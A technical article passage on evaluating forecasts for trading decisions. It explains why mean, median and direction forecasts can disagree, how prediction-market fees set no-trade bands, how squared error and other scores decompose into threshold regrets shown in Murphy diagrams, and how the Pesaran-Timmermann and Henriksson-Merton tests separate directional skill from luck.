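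Taleb concludes that a good record on yes/no forecasts need not lead to good results in practice, and that under some distributions it is likely to be a reverse indicator. The second claim holds only if the rare large moves go against the more likely direction, as they do in both examples above. If the crash were instead a rare jump to +10, and +2 were still the usual outcome, anyone who got the direction right would make money.

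### The Danish price spread

In *When and How Should a Power Trader Engage in Arbitrage?*, Heiser, Kazempour and Pourahmadi (2026) describe a real spread whose mean and median have opposite signs. A wind farm in western Denmark sells power in the day-ahead auction. It settles any difference between what it sold and what it produces at the balancing price, which depends on whether the power system as a whole has a surplus or a deficit. The spread is the day-ahead price minus the balancing price. Balancing prices began to behave differently after a change in March 2025 to the way balancing reserves are activated. From then until February 2026, the spread had a median of +16.7 euros per MWh and a mean of −3.3.

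The day-ahead price was therefore usually higher than the balancing price, often by a wide margin. Occasional peaks in the balancing price produced negative spreads large enough to pull the mean below zero. For example, if the spread averaged +15 in nineteen hours out of twenty and −350 in the twentieth (invented figures), the mean would be about −3.3.

The wind farm can bet on this spread by selling more or less in the auction than it expects to produce. Let b be the amount it sells day-ahead, w the amount it produces, D the day-ahead price and B the balancing price. Its revenue is

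$$bD+(w-b)B=b(D-B)+wB.$$

Only the first term on the right depends on b, so a trader who knew both prices in advance would sell the farm's full capacity day-ahead when the spread D − B is positive and nothing when it is negative. Heiser and colleagues derive this all-or-nothing rule and add that when the predicted sign of the spread may be wrong, the trader also has to decide how far to depart from the production forecast.

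For a risk-neutral trader whose bids don't move the prices, the formula gives an expected revenue of b times the mean spread, plus a term that doesn't depend on the bid. The best bid is still all or nothing, but it depends on the sign of the mean spread rather than on which sign is more likely. A trader who knew only the two Danish figures should have sold nothing in the auction, even though the auction price was usually the better one.

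The farm in the Danish study has a capacity of 7.2 MW. Suppose it expects to produce 4 MWh in an hour but sells 7.2 MWh, so it has to buy 3.2 MWh at the balancing price. At the median spread it gains 3.2 × 16.7 = 53 euros. In one of the invented bad hours it loses 3.2 × 350 = 1,120 euros, about as much as it gains in 21 median hours.

One argument for forecasting direction is that it is easier than forecasting the mean. The mean of −3.3 depends heavily on a few peaks, and a year with fewer of them could well have had a positive mean and almost the same median. Taleb makes the related point that model errors affect real payoffs more than yes/no forecasts. This suggests that a trader should be unsure of the mean, and perhaps trade less, but it doesn't make the median a substitute for the mean. Heiser and colleagues' own trading model predicts the sign, but they choose the confidence needed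 to act on a prediction by looking at profit.

The size of the peaks matters as well as their number. Suppose two markets each have a 5% chance of a peak above 50 euros. If large peaks follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding K is proportional to K^−α, the peaks above K average Kα/(α − 1). If α = 3 in the first market, its peaks above 50 average 75 euros. If α = 1.15 in the second, a value Taleb uses as an illustration, they average 383 euros. A trader exposed to these peaks would lose about five times as much in the second market, but a forecaster who gave the right probability of a peak would have the same record in both. Under a normal distribution this problem shrinks as the threshold rises, because outcomes above a very high threshold mostly exceed it by little.

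### Predicting the sign from volatility

The direction of a return can also be predictable when the expected return is the same in every period, even if the distribution is perfectly symmetrical. Christoffersen and Diebold (2006), in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics*, showed that changes in volatility make the sign of a return predictable as long as the expected return is not zero. Forecasters can partly predict volatility, which changes over time, so they should expect to be able to partly predict signs too.

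If returns follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

$$P(Y>0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the mean return is 0.5% every month. In a calm month with a standard deviation of 2%, the probability of a rise is Φ(0.25), or 0.60. In a volatile month with a standard deviation of 5%, it is Φ(0.1), or 0.54. A wider distribution spreads more of its probability below zero, and the chance of a rise moves towards one half.

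| | Calm month | Volatile month |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a rise | 60% | 54% |
| Chance of a return above 1% | 40% | 46% |
| Chance of a move of more than 1% either way | 63% | 84% |

A risk-neutral trader gains nothing from this. Buying earns 0.5% minus the cost on average in both kinds of month, so the trader should buy in both if the cost is below 0.5% and in neither if it is above. If the cost is 1%, a trade in the right direction would have been profitable more often in volatile months, and a forecaster who predicts volatility well can also predict these trade-triggering events well. But buying still loses 0.5% on average in both kinds of month.

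The hit rate doesn't improve either. A rise is more likely than a fall in both kinds of month, so the best directional forecast is "up" with or without a volatility forecast. A score for probabilities improves only slightly. If calm and volatile months are equally common, always forecasting the average probability of 57% gives an expected squared error of 0.245, and forecasting 60% in calm months and 54% in volatile ones lowers it to 0.244. The difference between the two probabilities is even smaller over shorter periods, because the mean shrinks in proportion to time and the standard deviation only with its square root. Over one of the month's 21 trading days, assuming the days are independent, the chance of a rise is 52.2% in a calm month and 50.9% in a volatile one.

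A trader who dislikes risk can benefit from knowing the volatility. With the penalty on squared gains and losses used earlier, and free trading, the best position is inversely proportional to the expected squared return, which is 4.25 in calm months and 25.25 in volatile ones. The trader should hold about six times as much in calm months, which roughly doubles the expected payoff after the penalty compared with the best fixed position. Choosing these positions requires forecasts of the mean and the volatility, but not of the probability of a rise.

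The trader also could not have worked out the expected return from that probability alone. A mean of 0.5% with a standard deviation of 2% gives a 60% chance of a rise, and so does a mean of 1.25% with a standard deviation of 5%. At a cost of 1%, the trader should stay out in the first case and buy in the second.

### When the answers agree

In a symmetrical distribution the mean and the median are equal. A rise is therefore more likely than a fall exactly when the expected change is positive, and the spread is more likely than not to exceed the cost exactly when the expected spread exceeds the cost. If the cost is positive, a rise can still be more likely than a fall when the expected spread is below the cost. For example, if the mean spread is 0.8 and the cost is 1, a rise is more likely than a fall, but buying loses 0.2 on average.

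When trading is free, comparing with the cost is the same as comparing with zero, but the median and the mean can still disagree, as they do in western Denmark. All four answers are sure to agree only if trading is free and the distribution is symmetrical.

Even when the distribution is symmetric, threshold accuracy can reward a forecast that leads to the wrong decision. A forecaster maximizes expected threshold accuracy by naming the most probable of the three classes, and that class can have a probability well below one half. Take the spread with a mean of 0.8 again and suppose it is normal with a standard deviation of 5. It has a 48% probability of being above 1, a 36% probability of being below −1, and only a 16% probability of being in between. The most probable class is "buy", but the trader should do nothing. When the cost is small compared with the usual size of the moves, "do nothing"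 is rarely the most probable class, so a forecaster scored on threshold accuracy will rarely forecast it, even when the case for trading is weak.

### Contracts with a fixed payout

For some contracts, a trader needs only the probability of an event. Ehm and colleagues give the example of Quinn, a hypothetical bettor who can bet on whether an outcome will exceed some threshold, and who wins or loses fixed amounts. He needs only the probability that the outcome will exceed the threshold, because his payoff doesn't depend on how far above or below it the outcome is.

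Prediction markets sell contracts like Quinn's. A "yes" contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "no" contract pays one dollar if the event doesn't happen. Suppose "yes" costs p dollars, "no" costs 1 − p and the fee is f for either. (In practice the two prices usually add up to slightly more than a dollar.) If the trader's probability for the event is q, the expected profits are

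$$\text{yes: } q-p-f,\qquad \text{no: } (1-q)-(1-p)-f=p-q-f.$$

The trader should therefore buy "yes" if q is above p + f, buy "no" if q is below p − f, and otherwise make no trade. The no-trade band now surrounds the price and is measured in probability.

Kalshi, a large US prediction market, set its general fee for C contracts at a price of P dollars to 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P) dollars, rounded up to the next cent. It charges nothing when the contracts settle. The fee per contract is highest, at 1.75 cents, when the price is 50 cents. InGame (2026), a guide to prediction-market fees, still listed that maximum in September 2026.

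The fee on 100 "yes" contracts at 60 cents is 0.07 × 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.68 dollars, or 1.68 cents per contract. The fee on 100 "no" contracts at 40 cents is the same. A trader should buy "yes" if they put the probability of the event above 61.68% and "no" if they put it below 58.32%.

| Trader's probability | Expected profit from "yes" | Expected profit from "no" | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
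| 65% | +3.32 cents | −6.68 cents | buy "yes" |
| 60% | −1.68 cents | −1.68 cents | nothing |
| 55% | −6.68 cents | +3.32 cents | buy "no" |

In the last row the trader bets against an event that they think will probably happen, so the four answers can differ even here. The chance that "yes" gains in value and the chance that it gains more than the fee are both q, and a forecaster would compare them with 50%. The expected gain is positive only if q is above 60%, and it covers the fee only if q is above 61.68%. If the contract cost 50 cents and trading were free, 50% would be the right cutoff for all four.

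The width of the band depends on the exchange. Polymarket US's undated *Trading Fee Schedule* sets a fee of 0.10% of the amount paid for anyone who accepts an existing offer. The fee on 100 contracts at 60 cents is 6 cents, so the trader should buy "yes" if the forecast is above 60.06%. A forecast of 61% would lead to a trade there but not at Kalshi.

A trader can profit from sign predictability with a contract of this kind. Suppose a contract paid a dollar whenever the monthly return in the volatility example was positive, and its price stayed at 57 cents in both calm and volatile months. A trader who knew the volatility would buy "yes" in calm months and "no" in volatile ones, and would make a little over 1 cent per contract on average after the Kalshi fee. The risk-neutral trader who bought the asset itself earned nothing from the same knowledge.

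The rule doesn't require the price to be a good estimate of the probability. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026), a study of 23 million sports trades on Kalshi, found that prices matched the actual frequencies in the middle of a contract's life and departed from them sharply in the last ten minutes. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that low-priced ones won far less often than they needed to break even after fees. Part of the reason is that fees take a larger share of a low price. The fee at 10 cents is 0.63 cents, or 6.3% of the price, against 0.7% at 90 cents. A forecaster who can tell when prices are wrong in these ways adds information that simply repeating the price would not.

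The profit from such trades can therefore score probability forecasts, but it measures a forecaster against the market. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) applies the rule without fees to election forecasts. Each day, an imaginary trader compares a forecaster's probability with the Kalshi price and buys one contract on the side the forecaster favours. Every model based on polls lost money in every group of presidential contests. A trader who used prices from PredictIt, another exchange, as forecasts lost 85 cents per dollar on the national race and roughly broke even on two Senate races. These figures are weaker evidence about the forecasters than they seem, because all the daily trades on a race settle on the same result. A large loss on the national race may show only that the trader spent months on the losing side of one event.

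This assumes that the trader holds the contract until it settles. Someone who plans to sell it next week needs the mean again, because next week's price can take many values. Taleb also points out that a fixed payout can't protect anyone against a loss of unknown size, so prediction markets can't hedge most economic risks. On the Danish spread, someone able to place a fixed-payout bet at even odds, in every hour, that the day-ahead price would be above the balancing price would have made money by winning more often than not, but someone who acted on the same prediction by selling extra power day-ahead in every hour would have lost 3.3 euros per MWh on average.

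A single probability can't close this gap, but probabilities for every possible threshold can, because together they determine the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y]=\int_0^\infty P(Y>t)\,dt-\int_{-\infty}^0 P(Y<t)\,dt.$$

For the rare jump, the probability of exceeding t is 0.3 for every t from 0 to 10, which adds 3 to the mean. The probability of falling below t is 0.7 for every t from −2 to 0, which subtracts 1.4. The mean is therefore 1.6. In Taleb's terms, reproducing an open-ended payoff takes an infinite series of yes/no bets.

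## Squared error as an average over every possible threshold

Squared error is a sum of many simple regrets, just as an open-ended payoff can be built from many yes/no bets. Ehm and colleagues proved that every score consistent for the mean is a weighted total of the regrets of investors who face different thresholds. The weights determine how much each investor's regret counts toward the score.

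### One investor, one threshold

Suppose an investor can pay t for an uncertain return y, and does so whenever the forecast x is above t. Someone who knew the outcome would pay whenever y is above t. The two decisions differ only when t lies between the forecast and the outcome. In that case the investor has either paid t for something worth less, and lost t − y, or passed up something worth more, and missed a gain of y − t. Either way the regret is the distance from the outcome to the threshold:

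$$S_t(x,y)=\begin{cases}|y-t| & \text{if } t \text{ lies between } x \text{ and } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is the elementary score. If the forecast equals t exactly, the investor stays out. Take a forecast of 1.5 and an outcome of 6. An investor with a threshold of 2 would have had to pay 2, so by staying out they missed a gain of 4. One with a threshold of 5 missed a gain of 1. An investor with a threshold of 1 rightly invested and one with a threshold of 7 rightly stayed out, so neither has any regret.

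The elementary score is consistent for the mean at any threshold, because investing is profitable on average exactly when the mean return is above t. But at a single threshold, the forecast affects the score only through which side of t it falls on. For the investor with a threshold of 2, raising the forecast from 1.5 to 1.9 changes nothing, while raising it to 2.1 removes all the regret.

### Adding up the thresholds

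Squared error is twice the total of these regrets, with the same weight on every threshold:

$$(x-y)^2=2\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}S_t(x,y)\,dt.$$

With a forecast of 1.5 and an outcome of 6, the regret is 4.5 at a threshold of 1.5 and falls in a straight line to 0 at a threshold of 6. The region under that line is a triangle with base and height 4.5, so its area is 10.125, half the squared error of 20.25. The area is always half the squared error because the base and height always equal the size of the error.

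Other scores for the mean weight the thresholds unequally. Savage showed that, under mild conditions, a score is consistent for the mean only if it has the form

$$S(x,y)=\phi(y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(y-x),$$

where φ is a convex function, meaning that its slope never falls. When φ is smooth and x is below y, integrating by parts turns the right-hand side into

$$\int_x^y (y-t)\,\phi''(t)\,dt=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}S_t(x,y)\,\phi''(t)\,dt,$$

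and the case of x above y works the same way. The weight on threshold t is therefore φ″(t), which can't be negative because φ is convex. For squared error φ(t) = t², so the weight is 2 everywhere.

| Score | Usual purpose | Weight on threshold t |
|---|---|---|
| (x − y)² | general | 2 |
| y log(y/x) − (y − x) | counts | 1/t |
| y/x − log(y/x) − 1 | volatility | 1/t² |
| exponential family with parameter a | general | proportional to e^(at) |

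The scores in the second and third rows apply only to positive quantities and put most of their weight on low thresholds. The exponential family gives more weight to high thresholds when a is positive and to low ones when a is negative.

The result is older for probability forecasts. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) recounts that the statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that any proper score equals the expected payoff from a set of yes/no decisions when the decision maker doesn't yet know which one they will face. Read this way, squared error suits a user who has no idea what threshold they will face and gives a threshold of 2 the same weight as a threshold of two million. No probability distribution can spread its weight evenly over an unbounded range, so squared error is strictly a total rather than an average, but this doesn't change how it ranks forecasters.

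### The trader who can buy or sell

A spread trader has three choices, and the elementary score covers only two. But the trader's problem splits into two yes/no decisions. Imagine that the trader starts out having sold one unit, which earns −y − c. Cancelling the sale changes the payoff from −y − c to 0, a gain of y + c, so it amounts to paying −c for a return of y. Going on to buy one unit changes the payoff from 0 to y − c, which amounts to paying c for a return of y. The trader should take the first step if the forecast is above −c and the second if it is above c. Since the starting payoff doesn't depend on the forecast, the trader's regret R is the sum of the regrets from the two steps:

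$$R_c(x,y)=S_{c}(x,y)+S_{-c}(x,y).$$

The formula can differ from the earlier rule only when a forecast is exactly on the edge of the band. On day 3 of the five-day example, forecaster C forecast −3 and the spread was +6. With a cost of 2, the elementary score is 6 − 2 = 4 at the threshold 2 and 6 + 2 = 8 at the threshold −2, and these add up to 12, the regret found earlier.

Other traders have different pairs of thresholds. If buying costs 2 and selling costs 3, the thresholds are 2 and −3. For the trader who already held a unit and had paid half the cost of 2, they are 0 and −2.

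Combining the two formulas gives squared error in terms of trading costs:

$$(x-y)^2=2\int_0^{\infty}R_c(x,y)\,dc.$$

For C's third day, a trader with a cost below 3 sold and had a regret of 12, which adds up to 36 over those costs. A trader with a cost between 3 and 6 stayed out and missed 6 − c, which adds 4.5. The total is 40.5, and twice that is 81, the square of the error of 9.

MSE adds together the regrets of traders with every cost from zero upwards, including costs that nobody pays, so it doesn't show which traders have the regret. Forecaster B, for example, has an MSE of 11.2, but a trader who follows B has no regret at any cost above 1 and up to 3. If everyone in the market pays between 1.5 and 3, all of B's MSE comes from costs that nobody pays. Six-sevenths of it comes from traders with costs above 3, whom B would have led into trades that earn too little to cover those costs.

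### Direction weighted by the size of the move

For a trader who pays nothing to trade, both thresholds are zero and the regret is twice the elementary score at zero, which is

$$S_0(x,y)=\begin{cases}|y| & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ have opposite signs},\\ 0 & \text{if they have the same sign.}\end{cases}$$

This is a direction score that weights each wrong call by the size of the move it missed. The loss function that Blaskowitz and Herwartz recommended for directional forecasts and some tests for directional skill use the same idea. Over the five days, A's total is 0, B's is 1 + 1 = 2 and C's is 6. A trader with perfect foresight and no trading costs would have earned 15. Subtracting twice each total from 15 gives 15, 11 and 3, the profits found earlier.

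The expected hit rate is best for a forecast with the sign of the more likely direction, whereas the expected size-weighted score is best for one with the sign of the mean. In the rare-jump example, the spread was +10 with probability 0.3 and −2 with probability 0.7, so its mean was +1.6. Always forecasting −2 gives the higher hit rate, but its expected size-weighted score is 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is worse than the 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 from forecasting the mean. Like any elementary score, S₀ describes only one user, so a forecaster with a perfect S₀ could still be useless to someone with a trading cost, as A was.

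### Absolute error and the Brier score

MAE isn't consistent for the mean, so no set of weights on these investors can produce it. It adds up the regrets of bettors with fixed stakes, like Quinn. If a contract that pays a dollar when the outcome exceeds t costs 60 cents, Quinn's regret is 60 cents after buying one that loses and 40 cents after passing up one that wins. He should buy if the chance of exceeding t is above 60%, which means the 40% quantile (the value that the outcome falls below 40% of the time) is above t.

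For a quantile at level α, the elementary score is α if the forecast was too low to trigger a winning bet, 1 − α if it triggered a losing one, and otherwise 0. Ehm and colleagues showed that every score consistent for that quantile is a weighted total of these. With equal weights, the total is α(y − x) when the outcome is above the forecast and (1 − α)(x − y) when it is below, which is the usual score for quantile forecasts. At α = ½ this is half the absolute error. The absolute error of 4.5 between a forecast of 1.5 and an outcome of 6 is therefore the total regret of bettors who can win or lose one unit at even odds, with one bettor for each threshold. This is one more reason to doubt the argument that MAE suits trading because profits are linear in prices, since the profits of these bettors don't depend on the size of the price move.

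Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, covers the intermediate case, where the investor's profits and losses grow with the outcome but only up to a cap. Adding up those regrets gives Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology chose it for temperature forecasts after concluding that the public would rather have five errors of 1°C than four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, but sees an error of 9°C as not much worse than one of 8°C.

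For probability forecasts, the standard example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The thresholds are now the probability cutoffs of the cost-loss model. With the loss L as the unit of money, a user with cutoff t wastes t by protecting needlessly and would have saved 1 − t by protecting against an event that did happen:

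$$(p-y)^2=2\int_0^1 S_t(p,y)\,dt.$$

If the forecast is a 30% chance of ice and ice forms, every road authority with a cutoff t above 30% has left its road ungritted and has a regret of 1 − t, while those with lower cutoffs have none. Integrating regret over all cutoffs gives 0.245, which is half the Brier score of 0.7² = 0.49. Because cutoffs run from 0 to 1, this integral is also an average, so the Brier score is twice the average regret of users whose cutoffs are spread evenly over that range. But the real cutoffs that Richardson collected were all 12.5% or lower. Seven-eighths of the Brier score's weight goes to cutoffs higher than any of those.

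The logarithmic score, which is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't, has a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), so it gives more weight to users with cutoffs close to 0 or 1. This can change which forecasts rank higher. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared four sets of day-ahead forecasts of solar flares. A Korean agency's forecasts beat those from Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193. But the agency's logarithmic score was infinitely bad, against Dublin's 0.587, because it had at least once given a probability of zero to something that then happened. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom they quote, thought it unacceptable to treat such a forecast as "an unforgivable sin". A forecast of zero would badly hurt a user with a cutoff of one in a million, but few people have such cutoffs.

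The approach extends to forecasts of a whole distribution. A common score for these, the continuous ranked probability score, is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most z", integrated over all z. The approach doesn't work for probabilities of three or more categories, such as buy, do nothing and sell. Ehm and colleagues cite results in convex analysis implying that no small family of elementary scores exists for that case.

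### Reading a Murphy diagram

An evaluator who doesn't know the users' thresholds can keep the regret at each threshold separate instead of adding them up. Ehm and colleagues proposed plotting each forecaster's average elementary score against the threshold. They named the plot the Murphy diagram after Allan Murphy, who had drawn similar diagrams for weather forecasts in the 1970s. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (Wüthrich, 2026) lists it among the most popular tools for checking insurance premiums. Here are some points on the curves for the five-day example.

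| Threshold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| −3.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Lower curves are better. The area under each curve is half the MSE, which is 3.05 for A, 5.6 for B and 8.1 for C. (Dimitriadis and colleagues double the elementary score, so in their diagrams for probability forecasts the area is the Brier score itself, and the height at ½ is the misclassification rate.) The regret of a trader with cost c is the height at c plus the height at −c. At a cost of 2, the regret is 1.4 a day for A, 0 for B and 2.4 for C. At a cost of 3.5, it is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for C, so C is slightly better than A. This is because C's forecast led to a slightly profitable sale on day 4, while A's forecasts were too close to zero to lead to any trade.

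If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, and is below it somewhere, the first forecaster dominates the second. The dominant forecaster does at least as well on squared error and on every other score consistent for the mean, and serves every risk-neutral trader at least as well, whatever their costs. If the curves cross, some investors would do better with one forecaster and some with the other. None of A, B and C dominates another.

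Comparing two forecasters at every threshold takes only a finite number of checks. Two forecasts lead to different decisions only when the threshold lies between them, and there the difference in regret changes linearly with the threshold. For a given set of data, it is therefore enough to compare the curves at the values the two forecasters gave and just below each of them.

Sometimes one forecast does dominate another. Ehm and colleagues compared forecasts of US recessions from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists, with those of a statistical model based on interest rates. Over 186 quarters the survey had the lower average regret at every cutoff, though the difference was statistically clear only at low cutoffs. In another of their examples, which had ten artificial forecasters and 21 events, one forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45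 pairs.

Krüger and Ziegel (2018), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, give conditions under which one forecaster dominates another. Call a forecaster calibrated if, for example, the spread averages +3 over all the days on which the forecast is +3. Of two calibrated forecasters, the one whose forecasts vary more dominates the other. "Vary more" has a technical meaning here, which for normal distributions with the same mean is just a larger variance. A calibrated forecaster's forecasts can vary only if the forecaster knows something about the outcome. In Krüger and Ziegel's data, forecasts of the Dow Jones index's volatility based on option prices explained 64% of the variation over 3,580 days, against 48% for forecasts based on past returns. Both looked calibrated. A test rejected the hypothesis that the returns-based forecasts dominated the option-based ones, but found no evidence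 that the option-based forecasts failed to dominate.

If forecasts are not calibrated, their variation may be only noise. Forecasts of current-quarter US inflation that repeated the latest known figure varied more than those of the professional survey (a standard deviation of 1.16 against 0.92), but had a higher MSE (1.41 against 0.67). Here the survey forecasts appear to dominate.

### Why rankings cross

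Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gave three conditions that together guarantee the same ranking of two forecasters under every consistent score. Both forecasters' models must be correct, both must be free of estimation error, and one forecaster must know everything the other knows. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score, and in practice at least one nearly always fails.

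In one of Patton's examples, only the last condition fails. The outcome is the sum of three independent parts: a regular signal that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a crisis signal that is −5 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, and noise with variance 1. One forecaster sees only the regular signal and forecasts +0.75 or −1.25. The other sees only the crisis signal and forecasts −5 or 0. Both are honest and perfectly calibrated.

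The crisis forecaster has the lower MSE, 2.00 against 2.19, but the two forecasters' curves cross at a threshold of about −0.83. If the outcome is a spread, a trader with a cost below 0.83 earns more from the regular forecaster, who gives frequent signals of small moves. A trader with a higher cost, up to 5, earns more from the crisis forecaster.

| Trading cost | Average profit, regular forecaster | Average profit, crisis forecaster |
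|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.15 |

The MSE ranking is right for the last two traders and wrong for the first.

The ranking of real forecasts can also change with the threshold. Patton compared one-year forecasts of US inflation from 1982 to 2016. On squared error, the Federal Reserve staff beat the survey of professional forecasters, which beat a University of Michigan survey of consumers, but these rankings switched under scores that put enough extra weight on high or low thresholds. Ehm and colleagues found that the professionals did better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, perhaps because the consumers' forecasts better matched a run of high inflation up to 1992. Neither comparison is strong evidence about who forecasts better, because none of Patton's differences was statistically significant and the confidence bands in Ehm and colleagues'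 Murphy diagram included zero at every threshold.

Those bands apply to one threshold at a time, so someone who scans the whole diagram for a threshold at which a favoured forecaster wins will often find one by luck. Barendse and Patton's tests compare forecasts across a range of scores at once, and they also apply to Murphy diagrams.

Patton advises telling forecasters the exact score in advance, because naming the mean as the target isn't enough. Ehm and colleagues call this "a very valid point" for forecasters who are paid by results, but note that a national weather service has many users, and that costs may be unknown or confidential. They recommend the diagram for those cases. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017), which extends the diagram to forecasts of average losses on the worst days, points out that the comparison may be inconclusive and somebody may still have to choose.

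### Putting the weight where the traders are

Between one threshold and all of them lies a range. Often nobody knows each trader's exact cost, but everyone agrees that it is somewhere between, say, 1 and 3. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, splits a score into parts by dividing up the thresholds. Cutting squared error at a threshold a gives

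$$(x-y)^2=2\int_{-\infty}^{a}S_t(x,y)\,dt+2\int_{a}^{\infty}S_t(x,y)\,dt.$$

If the forecast is 1.5 and the outcome is 6, the squared error is 20.25. Splitting it at a threshold of 2 gives 4.25 from the thresholds below 2 and 16 from those above. Each part is consistent for the mean.

Taggart simulated 10,000 outcomes and two forecasting systems. One made errors of the same typical size throughout, and the other was accurate when the outcome was below 10 and poor when it was above. Their MSEs were 4.02 and 4.14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Splitting the MSE at a threshold of 10 showed two large differences that nearly cancelled in the total. The steady system scored 2.65 on the lower part against 0.61 for the uneven one, and 1.36 on the upper part against 3.53. The Murphy curves crossed at about 8, so users with thresholds below that should follow the uneven system and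 the rest should follow the steady one.

Scoring forecasts only on the days that mattered, such as days with heavy rain, rewards exaggeration. Taggart shows that if only days with at least 20 mm of rain count, a forecaster who thinks heavy rain is possible but unlikely does best by forecasting the average rainfall of a heavy day, every day. A trader who judged forecasters only on days when the spread exceeded the cost would encourage the same exaggeration. Weighting the thresholds can give the same emphasis without this problem, because every day is scored and forecasters still do best by honestly reporting their mean.

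Each cost gives the spread trader two relevant thresholds, one positive and one negative. If costs lie between 1 and 3, the weight should go on thresholds from 1 to 3 and from −3 to −1. For the five-day example, this weighting gives the following averages.

| Forecaster | All thresholds (MSE) | Costs from 1 to 3 only | Profit at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.1 | 4.1 | 0 |
| B | 11.2 | 0 | 7 |
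| C | 16.2 | 9.6 | −5 |

The weighted score ranks the forecasters in the same order as profit does, although it uses only a rough idea of the cost. It is no use to a trader whose cost is 4. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) gives the same warning about its own weighted scores, which leave out all users with thresholds beyond a cutoff.

A sharp cut also gives the same score to forecasts that differ only outside the chosen range. An evaluator can avoid these ties by using a weight that changes gradually. One of Taggart's weights rises smoothly from nearly 0 far below the cut to nearly 1 far above it but never reaches either, so a forecaster still has some reason to get every number right.

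## How to tell skill at direction from luck

Weighted scores can show which of two forecasters did better on a given set of days, but not whether either was more than lucky. For forecasts of direction, comparing the hit rate with the 50% expected from a coin toss is misleading when rises are more common than falls. If a price rises in 70% of periods, a forecaster who always says "up" has a hit rate of 70%, and one who says "up" at random 90% of the time is right in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of periods. Over 100 periods, the first forecaster's hit rate is four standard errors above 50%, although neither forecaster knows anything about when the price will rise.

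Solving this base-rate problem requires comparing the hit rate with what the same mix of "up" and "down" calls would score if the calls were unrelated to the outcomes.

### The Pesaran-Timmermann test

Pesaran and Timmermann (1992) built a test on this comparison in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 calls with the following results.

| | Price rose | Price fell | Total |
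|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "up" | 58 | 17 | 75 |
| Forecast "down" | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

1. Find the hit rate, P. Here it is (58 + 13)/100 = 71%.
2. Find the hit rate expected if the calls were independent of the outcomes. With u for the share of rises and v for the share of "up" calls, it is P* = uv + (1 − u)(1 − v). Here it is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60%.
3. Divide the difference by its standard error:

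$$PT=\frac{P-P^*}{\sqrt{4u(1-u)\,v(1-v)\,(T-1)/T^2}},$$

where T is the number of forecasts. The standard error is 0.0395, so the statistic is 0.11/0.0395 = 2.79.

If the forecaster has no skill and T is large, the statistic follows a standard normal distribution. A value of 2.79 or more would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time, so this forecaster probably has some skill. The test can't be applied to a forecaster who always says "up", because v(1 − v) in the denominator and the difference in the numerator are then both zero.

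For T forecasts, the statistic has a maximum of T/√(T − 1), reached when every direction is right. For 100 forecasts the maximum is 10.05. The Economics Network's case study gives two artificial sets of 100 forecasts. The first has an MSE of 11 and a statistic of 0.75, and the second has an MSE of 44,558 and a statistic of 10.05. The second set must therefore have every direction right, although its forecasts typically miss by about 200.

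A significant result shows that the calls carry information, but not that anyone should follow them literally. Suppose the table had 56 and 19 in the top row and 14 and 11 in the second. The hit rate would be 67%, lower than the 70% from always saying "up", but the statistic would be 1.77, which is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. The price falls after 44% of the "down" calls, compared with 30% of the time overall, but a rise is still more likely than a fall after a "down" call. If rises and falls are equally large and trading is free, a trader should buy after either call.

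### The Henriksson-Merton test

An earlier test looks at rises and falls separately. Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. II*, defined p₁ as the probability of a correct call when the market falls and p₂ as the probability of a correct call when it rises. (In their setting, "rises" means that shares do better than riskless bonds.) Forecasts have value if

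$$p_1+p_2>1.$$

Someone who says "up" at random 75% of the time will, on average, be right on 75% of the rises and 25% of the falls, which add up to 1. A forecaster who always says "up", whom Henriksson and Merton compare to a stopped clock, is right on 100% of the rises and 0% of the falls, which also add up to 1. The forecaster in the 100-call table was right on 58 of 70 rises and 13 of 30 falls, so the sum is 0.83 + 0.43 = 1.26. The excess over 1 is the Kuipers score. A sum below 1 is also useful, since a trader could profit by doing the opposite of what the forecaster says.

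The test takes the number of falls and the number of "down" forecasts as given, and calculates the probability that picking that many periods at random would get at least as many falls right as the forecaster did. This probability is exact, even in a small sample. *Qualitative Forecast Evaluation* (McIntosh and Dorfman, 1991) applied the test to seven sets of twelve hog-price forecasts, each covering eight rises and four falls.

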